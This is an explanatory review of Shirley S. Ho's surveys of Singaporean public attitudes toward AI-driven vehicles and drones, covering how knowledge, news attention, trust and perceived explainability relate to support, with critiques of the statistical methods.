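# Shirley S. Ho's surveys of public attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Singapore

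## Who was surveyed, about which technologies, and how

Shirley S. Ho is a professor of communication at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore who studies how people form opinions of new technologies. NTU's *Our People* lists her as President's Chair in Communication Studies and associate vice president for humanities, social sciences and research communication. Besides AI, she has studied attitudes to nuclear energy, cultured meat and other technologies that the public knows little about when they are introduced.

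Ho and her colleagues survey about a thousand Singapore residents at a time on a particular AI application, nearly always in transport: driverless cars, delivery drones, or passenger drones (air taxis flown by AI). Support for one application does not imply support for the rest of the AI industry, and the results do not measure opinion on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), on AI far more capable than today's, or on AI regulation in general.

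### The surveys in order

An earlier survey, *A Survey of Public Views and Attitudes Towards Science and Technology Issues* (Ho, Yang and colleagues, 2015), covered science and technology as a whole and reported on 967 citizens and permanent residents. Respondents overwhelmingly backed government funding of research, and nearly all thought science important to the economy. Yet a majority felt that science changes their way of life too fast, and their knowledge was patchy, with many unsure of the purpose of antibiotics or the safety of genetically modified food. This mix of strong support and patchy knowledge raises a question that Ho returns to in her later work on AI, whether knowing more about a technology leads people to back it. The overall totals can't answer it because they don't show whether the best-informed respondents were also the most supportive.

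Driverless cars were the first AI technology in Ho's surveys. In 2018 Ho's team surveyed about 1,000 citizens and permanent residents online, as Ho recounts in *What shapes our views of self-driving vehicles*. *Driving without the brain* (Ho, Leow and Leung, 2020) analysed the answers of 1,006 adults and found that willingness to use the cars was linked to values and feelings but had no clear link to science knowledge. A second paper drew on the same 1,006 people for an experiment with blog posts for and against driverless cars, according to Tech Xplore's *Safety concerns determine level of public support for driverless vehicles, finds study* (2021), which carried NTU's press text.

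The 2023 survey belongs to Project DesCartes, a French and Singaporean research programme funded on the Singapore side by the National Research Foundation. Ho leads the Singapore side of its social science team, which, according to DesCartes' *WP7*, aims to learn what the population expects of AI in smart cities and to write communication guidelines based on those expectations. Ho (2024), in *New article in Technology in Society (with Cheung)*, called this the project's "first survey". She wrote that article with her doctoral student Justin Cheung. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence* (Cheung and Ho, 2026) gives the fullest account of the survey's design. It covers delivery drones, while three earlier papers use a separate portion of the survey about passenger drones. Because all four papers draw on the same survey, agreement among them should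 not be counted as four confirmations.

Ho announced another project, ATTAIN*SG, short for "Achieving Public Trust in AI in Autonomous Vehicles in Singapore", in December 2022. Earlier that year, she and a graduate student had held focus groups on autonomous public transport. According to the project page of AI Singapore, the national programme that funds the work, a team from communication, law, engineering and the history of technology will gather the views of experts as well as the public. The project studies trust in the governance of AI, which brings it closer to AI policy than the other projects, though it too concerns AI that drives vehicles.

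### Two models of how people judge a technology

Researchers have long disagreed about how much knowledge matters to public opinion of science, and Ho's team designs its surveys around two rival answers. Under the knowledge deficit model, which Ho, Leow and Leung call the science literacy model, people oppose a technology because they know too little about it, so teaching them raises support. Under the cognitive miser model, which Cheung and Ho take from the psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor, people save mental effort by judging a technology through shortcuts, usually called heuristic cues, rather than by what they know about it. A cue might be trust in a source, a feeling, or an impression from the news.

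If the deficit model is right, Singaporeans who know far more about delivery drones should support them more than those who trust the government equally, follow the news equally closely and see the same benefits and risks. If the miser model is right, the extra knowledge should make almost no difference, and support should depend on trust, news and the other cues. A government that wants acceptance should therefore spend on teaching if the deficit model is right, and focus on who is speaking and whether people believe them if the miser model is right.

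Before Ho's team turned to AI, mental shortcuts had generally mattered more than knowledge in shaping attitudes toward nanotechnology and nuclear energy. Cheung and Ho tested this again for AI because, they argue, people take an active part in using AI systems and even treat them as partners, so understanding how the systems work may matter more than it does with other technologies. Several recent studies had also linked knowledge of AI or driverless cars with acceptance. The argument seems to fit chatbots better than delivery drones, which most residents would interact with about as little as they do with delivery vans now.

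Cheung and Ho count perceived benefits and risks among the heuristic cues, or mental shortcuts. But a person may believe that drones shorten delivery times because of something she has read and understood, and it is odd to call that belief a shortcut. Counting more beliefs as shortcuts will also make the cognitive miser model explain more of people's attitudes.

### What the statistics mean

To illustrate the statistics, suppose researchers ask 1,000 residents of a harbour town how much they support a driverless ferry, give them a ten-question quiz about it, and ask how much they trust the harbour authority. They find that residents with higher quiz scores are somewhat more supportive of the ferry and also trust the authority more.

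A standardised coefficient (β) measures how strongly a factor is associated with an outcome when the other measured factors are held constant. It is expressed in standard deviations, roughly the typical distance of people's answers from the average, so a quiz out of ten can be compared with a question on a five-point scale. Suppose the knowledge quiz alone has a β of 0.20. Residents who score one standard deviation above average on it are then, on average, 0.20 standard deviations above average in support for the ferry. If the researchers add trust in the authority to the calculation, β might be 0.50 for trust and zero for the quiz. Among residents with equal trust, those who know more would then be no more supportive, on average, than the others.

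Variance explained is the share of the variation in an outcome that all the factors account for together. In the example, the quiz and the trust question together account for 25% of the variation in residents' support for the ferry. The other 75% reflects things the researchers did not measure, plus noise in the answers.

Mediation is a pattern in which one factor is linked to an outcome through another. In the harbour town, knowledge goes with trust (0.40) and trust goes with support (0.50). Multiplying the two gives 0.20, the whole of the original link between knowledge and support. People could have learned about the ferry, come to trust the authority and so supported the plan. Trust could also have come first, with trusting residents both backing the ferry and learning more about it, and the numbers would be exactly the same. Researchers who question people only once can't tell which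 explanation is right. Cheung and Ho questioned people once, so they decline to make causal claims. When they write that a factor "predicts" support, they mean that it goes with support.

### The 2023 survey

A research company collected the responses online between 28 April and 17 May 2023. Respondents had to be citizens or permanent residents aged 21 or over, and the company used quotas to match the sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Before the survey, the team tested the questions on several people like the intended respondents to catch wording that they might misread.

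Before answering questions about delivery drones, respondents had to spend at least 30 seconds on a page with a short introduction to AI, a picture, and a definition of the technology as a drone that carries goods from place to place under the control of AI, with no human intervention in the flight. The page ensured that everyone had the same kind of drone in mind, but answers given just after a briefing may differ from what people would say in everyday conversation. The researchers later removed people who failed more than one of three attention checks or did not finish in a reasonable time, which left 1,002 respondents, including 910 citizens.

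Respondents answered most questions on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure support, the researchers asked how much respondents agreed with three statements, including "I support the deployment of autonomous delivery drones in Singapore." Seven other statements covered risk, such as "Autonomous delivery drones may not be secure from hackers." To measure knowledge, the researchers asked respondents to mark ten statements as true, false or not sure, such as "Autonomous delivery drones are used to deliver pizzas" (true). They wrote this quiz with engineers who work on drones in Singapore.

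The sample matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but it was more educated than the population. About 54% of respondents held a bachelor's degree or higher. In 2023, 36.6% of residents aged 25 and over who were not full-time students had a university qualification, according to *Singapore Population* (2024), published by SingStat, the national statistics office. Only 14 of the 1,002 respondents had no more than primary schooling. Education was not one of the quotas, so recruitment did not correct for this imbalance.

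The questionnaire was in English only. In the 2020 census, 17.3% of literate Chinese residents aged 15 and over could read only Chinese, and 9.4% of literate Malays could read only Malay, according to SingStat's *Literacy & Home Language*. The company could fill its ethnic quotas without reaching any of these people. Cheung and Ho add that an online survey leaves out older adults who are uncomfortable with technology.

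A sample with less schooling would probably have shown similar average support, because education was only weakly linked to support (β = 0.07, controlling only for other background characteristics). But that estimate comes from people who read English and answer surveys online, so it can't be used to predict the attitudes of elderly residents who do neither.

### The average answers

Cheung and Ho report the following averages. All are on the scale from 1 to 5 except the quiz.

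| Measure | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for delivery drones | 3.65 | 0.79 |
| Perceived benefits | 3.52 | 0.57 |
| Perceived risks | 3.63 | 0.58 |
| Trust in information from authorities | 3.69 | 0.76 |
| Trust in information from scientists | 3.56 | 0.71 |
| Trust in information from business leaders | 3.24 | 0.87 |
| Propensity to trust AI systems in general | 3.14 | 0.76 |
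| Attention to news about delivery drones | 2.92 | 0.98 |
| Knowledge quiz (correct answers out of 10) | 3.66 | 2.01 |

The average support score of 3.65 means that the typical respondent leaned towards agreement without reaching a 4. The share of Singaporeans who support delivery drones cannot be worked out from this average. The score also combines support for developing the drones, deploying them, and spending public money on the research, which people might well view differently. A respondent who likes the research but dislikes the idea of drones over her flat may score near the middle. Propensity to trust, the only measure in the table that concerns AI in general, is barely above the midpoint.

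Small gaps mean little, because chance could shift the average for support by about 0.05 in either direction even in a random sample of this size, and an online quota sample is not random. The researchers told respondents not to guess on the quiz and scored "not sure" as zero, so the result is not as bad as it looks beside the five out of ten that random guessing would average.

The trust figures are the most comparable, because the same people answered the same question about each source. Trust in authorities was 0.45 higher than trust in business leaders, which is a real difference. The 3.69 for authorities averages two ratings, one for the Singaporean government and one for international institutions such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The figure for scientists likewise combines those at universities with those who work for drone companies.

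The average scores of 3.63 for risks and 3.52 for benefits measure agreement with two different lists of statements, so they don't show that Singaporeans think the risks outweigh the benefits. The risk statements all concern what drones "may" do or fail to do, and it is easy to agree that a drone may malfunction or that jobs may be lost. One of the five benefit statements is that using delivery drones may bring the respondent social recognition, which a person could reject while expecting faster parcels and emptier roads. Different statements on either list might have reversed the order of the two scores.

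## Knowledge, values, and perceived benefits and risks

### Driverless cars

In the survey on driverless cars, Ho and colleagues measured two kinds of knowledge, which Tech Xplore describes as general science knowledge and knowledge of driverless cars. They compared these with attention to the media and with value predispositions, the existing values and feelings through which a person filters new information. They counted affect, meaning liking or disliking, as a value predisposition. Ho also mentions deference to scientists, a readiness to accept their views.

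Value predispositions were strongly associated with willingness to use the cars, and affect had the strongest link. Media attention and deference to scientists were also linked to willingness. Neither kind of knowledge had a statistically significant association with willingness.

People who liked driverless cars tended to see more benefits in them, and people who saw more benefits were more willing to use one. This accounted for part of the link between affect and willingness. The pattern is consistent with what psychologists call the affect heuristic, in which a person concludes that something must be useful because they like it. But the opposite order would fit the statistics just as well. A woman who works out that a driverless car would let her disabled father travel alone may come to like the cars for that reason.

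The strong result for affect is also not very surprising, because saying that you like driverless cars is nearly the same as saying that you would use one. The result for knowledge is more informative, because it could easily have come out the other way. But a survey of about 1,000 people can easily miss a β of 0.05, so the result doesn't rule out a small effect of knowledge.

Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, found something similar across 17 countries for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions but need a human ready to take over. People intended to use these cars mainly if they thought them useful, expected to enjoy them and felt that others approved. Saravanos's model did not include factual knowledge, so the study supports the finding about benefits and feelings but not the one about knowledge.

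### Delivery drones, one block of factors at a time

Cheung and Ho modelled support for delivery drones by adding predictors in six blocks, following their assumed causal order. The blocks were, in order, people's background, propensity to trust AI, attention to drone news, knowledge (which Cheung and Ho regard as a likely result of following the news), trust in sources, and perceived risks and benefits. At each step they recorded how much more of the variation in support the model explained and how the earlier coefficients changed.

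Background factors such as age, gender, education and housing explained 3.8% of the variation in support. Propensity to trust AI added 19.3 percentage points, and news attention added 7.1. Knowledge then added 0.8 points, with a β of 0.10. Among people with similar backgrounds, propensity to trust AI and news attention, those who did better on the quiz were slightly more supportive. Trust in sources added 16.8 points, and the β for knowledge fell to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Perceived risks and benefits added the last 4.5 points, and the β for knowledge fell to 0.02.

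Knowledge about delivery drones had a correlation of 0.25 with support. This association fell to 0.10 when background, propensity to trust and news attention were held constant, even before trust in sources was added to the analysis. People who know about delivery drones also tend to follow the news about them (a correlation of 0.33), so much of the apparent influence of knowledge may come from whatever makes a person follow the news.

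In their discussion, Cheung and Ho mistakenly write that perceived risks and benefits raised the share of variance explained by 0.168. Their table shows that this gain came from trust in sources, and that perceived risks and benefits added 0.045. The table's figures also depend on the order in which the blocks of variables were entered, because the last block can only explain variance that the earlier blocks did not.

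### How much each factor accounts for

Relative weights don't depend on the order in which factors are entered. The usual method, which is also the main one in the software that Cheung and Ho used, averages what each factor adds across every possible order of entry.

In the harbour town example, support for the driverless ferry has a correlation of 0.50 with trust in the authority and 0.20 with the quiz. If trust is entered first, it explains 25% of the variation in support and the quiz adds nothing. If the quiz is entered first, it explains 4% (0.20 squared) and trust adds 21 points. Averaging the two orders assigns 23 points to trust and 2 to the quiz. The quiz has a share even though its β is zero once trust is included, because the method divides the variation they both explain between them.

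Cheung and Ho's weights add up to the 52.2% of variance that all their factors explain together:

| Factor | β on entry | β in the final model | Relative weight (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | 0.29 | 0.29 | 12.42 |
| Trust in information from authorities | 0.29 | 0.24 | 11.79 |
| Trust in information from scientists | 0.27 | 0.21 | 10.75 |
| Propensity to trust AI systems | 0.45 | 0.11 | 5.45 |
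| Attention to news about delivery drones | 0.31 | 0.11 | 4.88 |
| Trust in information from business leaders | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) | 3.51 |
| Knowledge | 0.10 | 0.02 (not significant) | 1.25 |
| Perceived risks | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.51 |
| Seven background factors together | | | 1.63 |

Trust in the three sources accounts for 26 points, half of what all the factors together explain. Perceived benefits account for about another quarter, and perceived risk accounts for half a point.

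Trust in business leaders gets 3.51 points for the same reason that the quiz gets 2 in the harbour town. People who trust business leaders tend to support the drones (a correlation of 0.42), but they also tend to trust scientists (0.62) and authorities (0.53). Among people with the same level of trust in scientists and the same level of trust in authorities, those who trust business leaders more are no more supportive of the drones.

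The comparison probably understates the role of knowledge somewhat. Respondents rated their support, their trust and the benefits they saw on scales from 1 to 5 in one sitting, and a person inclined to mark 4s may well do so throughout, which strengthens the correlations among those answers. A habit of agreeing doesn't raise quiz scores, because five of the ten statements are true and five are false. The data don't show how large the distortion is, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 1 point and 26.

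### Why perceived risk counts for so little

Perceived risk was not significantly correlated with support for delivery drones (0.06). In the final model, which controls for other variables, people who saw more risk were significantly less supportive (β = −0.09). The two results are compatible because people who saw more risk also tended to see more benefit (a correlation of 0.27).

The correlation between perceived benefit and support was 0.59. Together with the other two correlations, it yields a β of 0.62 for benefits and −0.11 for risks in a regression with only those two predictors. Residents who are one standard deviation above average in perceived risk are on average 0.27 standard deviations above average in perceived benefit, which goes with 0.17 standard deviations more support (0.27 times 0.62). Their higher perceived risk goes with 0.11 less, leaving a difference of 0.06, which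 matches the correlation between perceived risk and support that Cheung and Ho observed. People who see more risk are less supportive only when compared with people who see equal benefits.

Earlier research had suggested that people who see more benefit in a technology see less risk in it, consistent with the affect heuristic. Cheung and Ho interpret their result as ambivalence, meaning that Singaporeans may find the drones both useful and risky. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey on medical AI in Singapore, cites a 2024 poll that also suggests ambivalence. In that poll, 64% of Singaporeans agreed that AI makes them excited and 56% reported nervousness, so at least 20% reported both. However, a tendency to agree with survey statements could produce the same pattern, since it would raise a person's scores for both benefits and risks.

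Cheung and Ho suspect that perceived risk has little influence on attitudes toward delivery drones because the drones are not yet common in Singapore. They also raise the more worrying possibility that people are dismissing the risks. This is unlikely, since respondents generally agreed that the drones may malfunction or be hacked, and supported them anyway. Safety may still matter to them, because in the experiment on driverless cars, respondents who read a blog post about the dangers took a less favourable view. A drone crash over a housing estate would presumably have a larger effect.

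### From knowledge to support through trust and benefits

Knowledge was more weakly associated with support once the analysis included trust and perceived benefits, so Cheung and Ho ran a mediation analysis to test whether knowledge was linked to support through those factors. Each additional correct quiz answer was associated with a 0.033-point increase in support through perceived benefits, on a scale from 1 to 5, and with increases of about 0.02 points each through trust in authorities and trust in scientists. The link through perceived risk was slightly negative (−0.004), because people who knew more also saw a little more risk. The analysis detected no link through trust in business leaders.

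The indirect paths add up to about 0.07 per correct answer, so a person who gets five more questions right would be about a third of a point more supportive. The remaining direct link was not significant, and Cheung and Ho call the pattern consistent with full mediation, meaning that knowledge is linked to support only through the other factors. However, their margin of error for the direct link runs from −0.004 to 0.034 per correct answer. The midpoint, 0.015, would be nearly a fifth of the total link, so a modest direct link remains quite possible.

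A bigger problem is that the mediation analysis controls for people's background but not for their propensity to trust AI or their attention to the news. Both are correlated with knowledge, trust in sources and support. The apparent path from knowledge through trust may arise partly because following the news leads people both to know more and to trust official sources more. The β of 0.10 from the step-by-step calculation controls for both factors, so it is the safer guide to how much knowledge matters.

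### Does the cognitive miser model win?

Cheung and Ho conclude that the cognitive miser model prevailed, mainly because knowledge made no detectable difference in the final model. But they also assume that knowledge comes before trust and perceived benefits. A resident might learn how delivery drones work, come to see their benefits, and so support them. Learning would have raised her support, as the deficit model predicts. Comparing her only with people who see equal benefits leaves out this effect.

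If Cheung and Ho's assumed order is correct, the right test of the deficit model is the β of 0.10 for knowledge, estimated before trust and perceived benefits were added. The 0.02 in the final model shows only that knowledge has little influence except through trust and perceived benefits. If trust comes first, which a single survey can't rule out, the lower figures are closer to the truth. Even 0.10 is small, however, and a government that relied on a teaching campaign to win people over would probably be disappointed.

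Cheung and Ho concede part of the point, writing that knowledge was relevant "at least to a certain extent" and that the two models may coexist. This is reasonable, but when perceived benefits are counted as a mental shortcut, almost any result would fit both models.

The quiz also limits what anyone can conclude. Most respondents got between one and six of the ten questions right. With so many scores bunched near the bottom (a floor effect), a real link between knowledge and support is harder to detect. Cheung and Ho acknowledge this and say that some technical questions may have been too hard for laypeople. The quiz also mixes facts that might encourage support with facts that might discourage it. Respondents earned a point for knowing that the United States had tested delivery drones, and another for knowing that Singaporean law did not make clear who is responsible after an accident,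 which gives them little reason to want more drones.

Knowledge was more closely associated with support for autonomous vehicles in Singapore than in China, although *Knowledge as a key determinant of public support for autonomous vehicles* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the Singapore results. Tan and colleagues ran five studies in China with 4,112 people in all. In one, people who answered more of 15 science questions correctly were more supportive of the vehicles (β = 0.109). In another, which used ten questions about the vehicles themselves, the β was 0.095. Knowledge explained only about 1% of the variation in support each time. Because Tan and colleagues did not hold trust or perceived benefits constant, the fair comparison is with Cheung and Ho's simple correlation of 0.25, which is more than twice as large. The papers reach opposite conclusions largely because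 Cheung and Ho then added other factors to their analysis.

Tan and colleagues also asked people to imagine particular situations. Those who knew more about autonomous vehicles were more supportive of having them on open roads, but not of riding in one themselves or having family or friends do so. This may help explain why Ho and colleagues, who asked about willingness to use the cars, found no link with knowledge in 2020. How much people thought they knew mattered more than what they did know, with a β between 0.21 and 0.31 in the same studies. Feeling well informed is closer to a mental shortcut than to knowledge, so this result fits the miser model rather well.

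Tan and colleagues came closest to testing whether teaching people about a technology changes their support for it. They had 808 people read three paragraphs about autonomous vehicles and then answer three questions on the text. Support rose for 45.5% of participants and fell for 34.7%. Each additional correct answer was associated with a change in support about two points more favourable on a 100-point scale. But the study had no comparison group that didn't read the text, and the people who learned the most may already have been inclined to become more supportive.

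Cheung and Ho note that in Ho's earlier study of nuclear energy, knowledge predicted support and news attention did not, while for alternative fish feed neither did. They speculate that people rely on mental shortcuts when a threat feels close and reason more carefully when it feels distant. They proposed this after seeing the results, and it fits them awkwardly. Singapore had no nuclear power station, but according to the quiz's answer key, delivering goods by drone was also illegal there, so it isn't obvious why drones should feel like the closer threat.

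Knowledge also appears to play a limited role in attitudes toward other uses of AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and argue that support for AI is "not merely a function of knowledge or technological literacy" but also depends on culture, ethics and people's relationship to institutions. Only ten of those studies dealt with autonomous vehicles, so the review is stronger evidence that the pattern extends beyond transport than that it holds for drones.

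Ho also co-wrote a paper with Xiaodong Yang, Liang Chen and others on people's intention to adopt generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. According to NTU Singapore's *New pub on GenAI tech adoption in CiHB (with Yang et al.)*, people who paid attention to media content about the technology formed beliefs about how much others use it. Those beliefs were linked to their own intention to adopt it through social norms, changes in attitude and fear of missing out. The announcement describes a "national survey" of 1,061 people without naming the country, so the paper can't be counted as evidence that the Singapore findings extend beyond transport.

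## News attention, explanations, and trust in AI and its engineers

Ho's three papers on passenger drones propose that following news about AI leads indirectly to public support for the drones. People who follow this news tend to feel that AI's workings can be explained to them. Those who feel this way trust the AI and its engineers more, and people with more trust are more willing to back the drones or fly in them. All three papers use the 2023 survey, so they don't confirm one another independently.

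### Who intends to ride an air taxi

Nearly half of the respondents (45.7%) said they intended to use air taxis, and 36.2% planned to use them regularly, according to NTU's *Close to 5 in 10 say they will take air taxis*. If the regular users are all among the 45.7%, nearly four in five of those who intended to fly planned to do so regularly. They answered without knowing the fare or the safety record, so the survey is probably a better measure of enthusiasm than of future ticket sales.

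In *Trust in artificial intelligence, trust in engineers, and news media*, Ho and Cheung (2024) started from the extended unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT2) to explain why some people were keener on AI than others. Business researchers published the model in 2012 to explain why consumers take up products such as the mobile internet. According to the model, people intend to use a technology if they think it is useful (performance expectancy) and easy to use (effort expectancy), and if people who matter to them think they should use it (social influence). It also helps if they have the means and support to use it (facilitating conditions), find it fun (hedonic motivation), think it is worth the price (price value) and already use it out of habit.

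Habit is a poor measure for air taxis because they did not yet operate in Singapore in 2023, so residents could not have a habit of using them. Mobile internet users, by contrast, had habits to report. Residents asked whether flying in an air taxi would become a habit can only say how often they expect to fly, which is almost the same as saying whether they intend to. Habit can therefore predict intention very strongly without explaining where the intention comes from, much as liking driverless cars went with willingness to ride in them.

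Ho and Cheung added four factors to the model: attention to the news, trust in the AI system, trust in the engineers who develop it, and attitude (a person's overall view of the drones). News attention, trust in the AI system and attitude were each directly linked to intention, as were several of the original factors, including usefulness and fun. Ho and Cheung argue that attitude belongs in the model when a technology is not yet available to the public. This seems right, since people who cannot try an air taxi have little to judge it by besides a general impression.

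People who trusted the AI system had a better attitude to air taxis, which accounted for part of their greater intention to use them (partial mediation). For trust in the engineers, attitude accounted for all of the link with intention that the analysis could detect (full mediation). Ho and Cheung take this difference as a sign that the two kinds of trust are separate.

The idea is plausible, since a resident may think highly of the engineers and still doubt that any software should fly her through a thunderstorm. But the difference between partial and full mediation is weak evidence for it, because it depends on whether the remaining direct link is statistically significant, and of two links of nearly the same size, one can be significant and the other not. News attention does not distinguish the two kinds of trust either, since its links with both were about equally strong.

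Studies of other groups give better evidence that trust matters. *Societal acceptance of urban air mobility based on the technology adoption framework* combined an earlier version of the same model with a measure of initial trust, and found that initial trust and social influence were the strongest predictors of whether people intended to use air taxis. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 3,235 people in Japan and the United Kingdom about AI in general. In both countries, people with more trust in the government, university scientists and other people also had more trust in AI. Only about a quarter of people in either country report high trust in the national government, so the link between trusting institutions and trusting AI is not limited to places like Singapore, where trust in government is high. However, Pickering and colleagues did not ask about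 engineers, and they too surveyed people only once.

### Feeling that the AI can be explained

Explainability is the middle link in the chain. In *Explainable AI and trust* (2025), Cheung and Ho used a survey to measure perceived explainability, which is how far people felt, before ever using a passenger drone, that its algorithms could be explained to them. In an accompanying blog post, they define explainable AI by how well lay users can understand an algorithm's decisions and its underlying model.

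A person can believe that a drone's decisions are explainable without understanding how the drone works. She may feel reassured after reading that engineers can trace each decision, yet be unable to say how the drone avoids a crane. Perceived explainability therefore resembles the feeling of being well informed that Tan and colleagues measured in China. A link between perceived explainability and support would likewise fit the cognitive miser model better than the deficit model.

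Cheung and Ho divided trust in the AI into three dimensions: the belief that it operates well (performance), that its objectives match people's own goals (purpose), and that it makes decisions appropriately (process). A passenger might believe that an air taxi will land safely (performance) and that its objective is to take her where she wants to go (purpose), yet dislike that it chooses routes by tracking people's phones (process).

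Respondents who paid more attention to AI news rated the drones' AI as more explainable, and those who found it more explainable had higher levels of all three kinds of trust. But only trust in performance was relevant to support, according to NTU's *New pub on Perceptions of AI-powered drones in PUS (with Cheung)*.

A chain like this can have a very small overall effect even when every link is real. Suppose that in the harbour town with the driverless ferry, news attention is associated with perceived explainability, explainability with trust in the ferry's performance, and that trust with support. If each association is 0.40, a respectable size for a survey, their product is 0.064. Residents who are one standard deviation above average in news attention would then be only about 0.06 standard deviations more supportive by this route. A council that doubled its press coverage to raise support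 through this chain might not notice any change.

### Why only performance seems to count

The dimensions of trust usually overlap, so the statistics do not show that Singaporeans are indifferent to what an AI is for or how it reaches decisions as long as it works. Suppose that among a town's residents, trust in a ferry's performance and trust in its purpose have a correlation of 0.80. Trust in performance has a correlation of 0.60 with support for the ferry, and trust in purpose has one of 0.50. When researchers enter both into the same regression, β is 0.56 for performance and 0.06 for purpose, the latter too small for a survey of 1,000 people to distinguish from zero. Purpose would seem irrelevant, even though residents who trust it are far more supportive than those who do not.

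Trust ratings overlapped heavily in the 2023 survey. For example, trust in information from scientists and trust in information from authorities had a correlation of 0.70. The result for passenger drones therefore shows that, of the three trust ratings, trust in performance is the best single predictor of support, but it doesn't show that the other two don't matter.

The choice of technology probably also favours performance. An air taxi's purpose is obvious, and the main worry is that it will crash. People have more reason to wonder about the purpose of an AI that recommends news or decides who gets a loan. The passenger drone papers don't test whether purpose and process would matter more for such systems.

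### Trust in the engineers

In their third passenger drone paper, *The effectiveness of explainable AI on human factors in trust models* (2025), Cheung and Ho asked a similar question about the people who build the AI. They divided trust in engineers into ability, benevolence and integrity, a division taken from research on trust within organisations. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* defines ability as the other party's skills and competence, benevolence as their having motives in line with one's own, and integrity as their keeping to principles one finds acceptable.

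Researchers on automation turned these qualities into performance, purpose and process because a machine can have ability, but people may not see it as having integrity or goodwill. The two papers therefore give closely matching results:

| Trust in the engineers | Closest match for the AI system | Linked to the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Yes, in both papers |
| Benevolence | Purpose | No, in either paper |
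| Integrity | Process | No, in either paper |

The outcome in the paper on the AI system was support, while the outcomes in the paper on engineers were attitudes toward the drones and willingness to use them. People who found the AI more explainable trusted the engineers more in all three respects, but only trust in the engineers' ability was associated with better attitudes and more willingness to use the drones.

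The match between the papers is less impressive than it looks, because the same people answered both sets of questions about the same drones. A respondent who thinks the engineers are skilled will naturally expect their drone to work. Because the dimensions overlap, benevolence and integrity could also play a role that the results don't show, as could purpose and process. People may also treat decency as a minimum requirement. If nearly everyone assumes that Singapore's engineers are honest enough, small differences in that belief won't predict who wants to fly. A scandal over falsified safety tests might still put off people who now give the engineers' honesty no thought.

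### Did anyone explain the AI to the respondents?

NTU's *Trust in engineers' skills drives use of unmanned 'flying cars'* (2026) reports that people are more receptive to the drones "when the underlying artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms are explained to them". The data don't show this, because the researchers asked people how explainable the AI seemed rather than comparing people who were given an explanation with people who were not. More accurately, people who felt the AI could be explained to them had more trust in its engineers. The paper's title, which refers to the "effectiveness" of explainable AI, could be misread in the same way.

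The survey's closest thing to an explanation was the introductory page for the delivery drone questions. It described the drone as flying itself using algorithms, but did not explain how those algorithms make decisions. If the passenger drone questions came with a similar page, everyone would have read it, so it could not account for differences between respondents.

The gap matters because real explanations do not reliably raise trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants each. In several experiments, explanations increased trust and reliance, especially heatmaps showing which parts of an image the AI had used. In others, explanations added to people's mental effort or slowed them down, and sometimes trust did not rise. The review correctly describes Cheung and Ho's study of engineers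 as one of *perceived* explainability.

An explanation may also give people good reason to trust a system less. A resident who learns that a drone's cameras work poorly in heavy rain may sensibly refuse to board it during the monsoon. *Describe or Direct?*, a 2026 paper on AI explanations in medical imaging, notes that explanations can increase trust, encourage critical thinking or reduce trust, and that too much trust can be as harmful as too little. By that standard, a government should judge an explanation by whether it leads people to trust safe systems and doubt unsafe ones. The passenger drone papers measure only how much people trust, so they can't show whether the trust is deserved.

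Cheung and Ho call for experiments comparing explanations given through audio, text or a humanlike character; short explanations with detailed ones; and explanations of what a system does with explanations of how or why it does it. Any of these experiments would test NTU's claim much better than the survey can, provided that some participants received no explanation.

### The order of the links

Because Ho's team surveyed people only once, causation might also run in reverse, with excitement about air taxis leading people to read more AI news and to believe they understand the technology.

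A general readiness to trust AI could also produce the whole pattern without any link causing the next. Cheung and Ho's delivery drone paper draws on an established framework that separates this disposition from trust that depends on the situation and trust learned by using a system. Ordinary residents had never ridden in air taxis, so they could hardly have learned trust that way, and disposition could influence their answers more. In the same survey, propensity to trust AI had a correlation of 0.39 with attention to delivery drone news and 0.46 with support for delivery drones. Someone with that disposition may well give higher ratings for explainability, performance and support.

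Surveying the same people twice would help show which came first. Researchers could question residents in January and July, then compare people who found the AI equally explainable in January but followed the news to different degrees. If those who followed the news more closely found the AI more explainable by July, the news would be a more likely cause, because their attention came before the change. Researchers could also check the reverse, whether people who supported air taxis in January went on to follow more news. A second survey still would not rule out an outside cause. An engineering student, for example, might read more AI news in January and feel surer of the technology in July mainly because of her course.

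### What kind of news people were following

News attention measures how closely people follow the news, not what the news contains. Ho and Cheung stress that attention should be associated with acceptance only where coverage is positive or neutral. News attention was associated with support for delivery drones, and Cheung and Ho checked the coverage by searching a news database for articles on the subject. They found 39 published in the five years before 17 May 2023 in *The Straits Times*, *The Business Times* and a government news service. Two coders rated the tone of each article and agreed completely that most were neutral or positive.

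Thirty-nine articles in five years is about one every seven weeks, so a resident who reported paying a lot of attention to print news about delivery drones could not have read very much of it. High attention may mostly be a sign of interest in drones, which would explain why attention goes with support even if the articles persuaded no one. The questionnaire also asked about television, online news and social media, where the tone may have been different. The article search required the word "Singapore", so it could have missed reports of accidents abroad.

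The passenger drone paper on explainability asked about attention to news on AI in general, so the coverage of delivery drones is an even poorer guide to the news relevant to that paper. *Exploring AI identity* (Tandoc, Seet and colleagues, 2025) analysed 336 articles about communicative AI, which converses with people, from three major Singapore news websites. Overall, the articles concentrated on benefits and advances and presented the AI as a tool, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 they dealt more with risks, regulation, responsibility and conflict.

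Ho's team ran its survey about five months after ChatGPT's release, so respondents who followed AI news had probably begun to see this more critical coverage. Attention to the news was still positively associated with perceived explainability and trust. Good news may still have outweighed bad, or articles on regulation may have reassured readers that someone was overseeing AI. Tandoc and colleagues studied chatbots and similar systems, though, and readers may not apply what they learn about a chatbot's mistakes to an aircraft.

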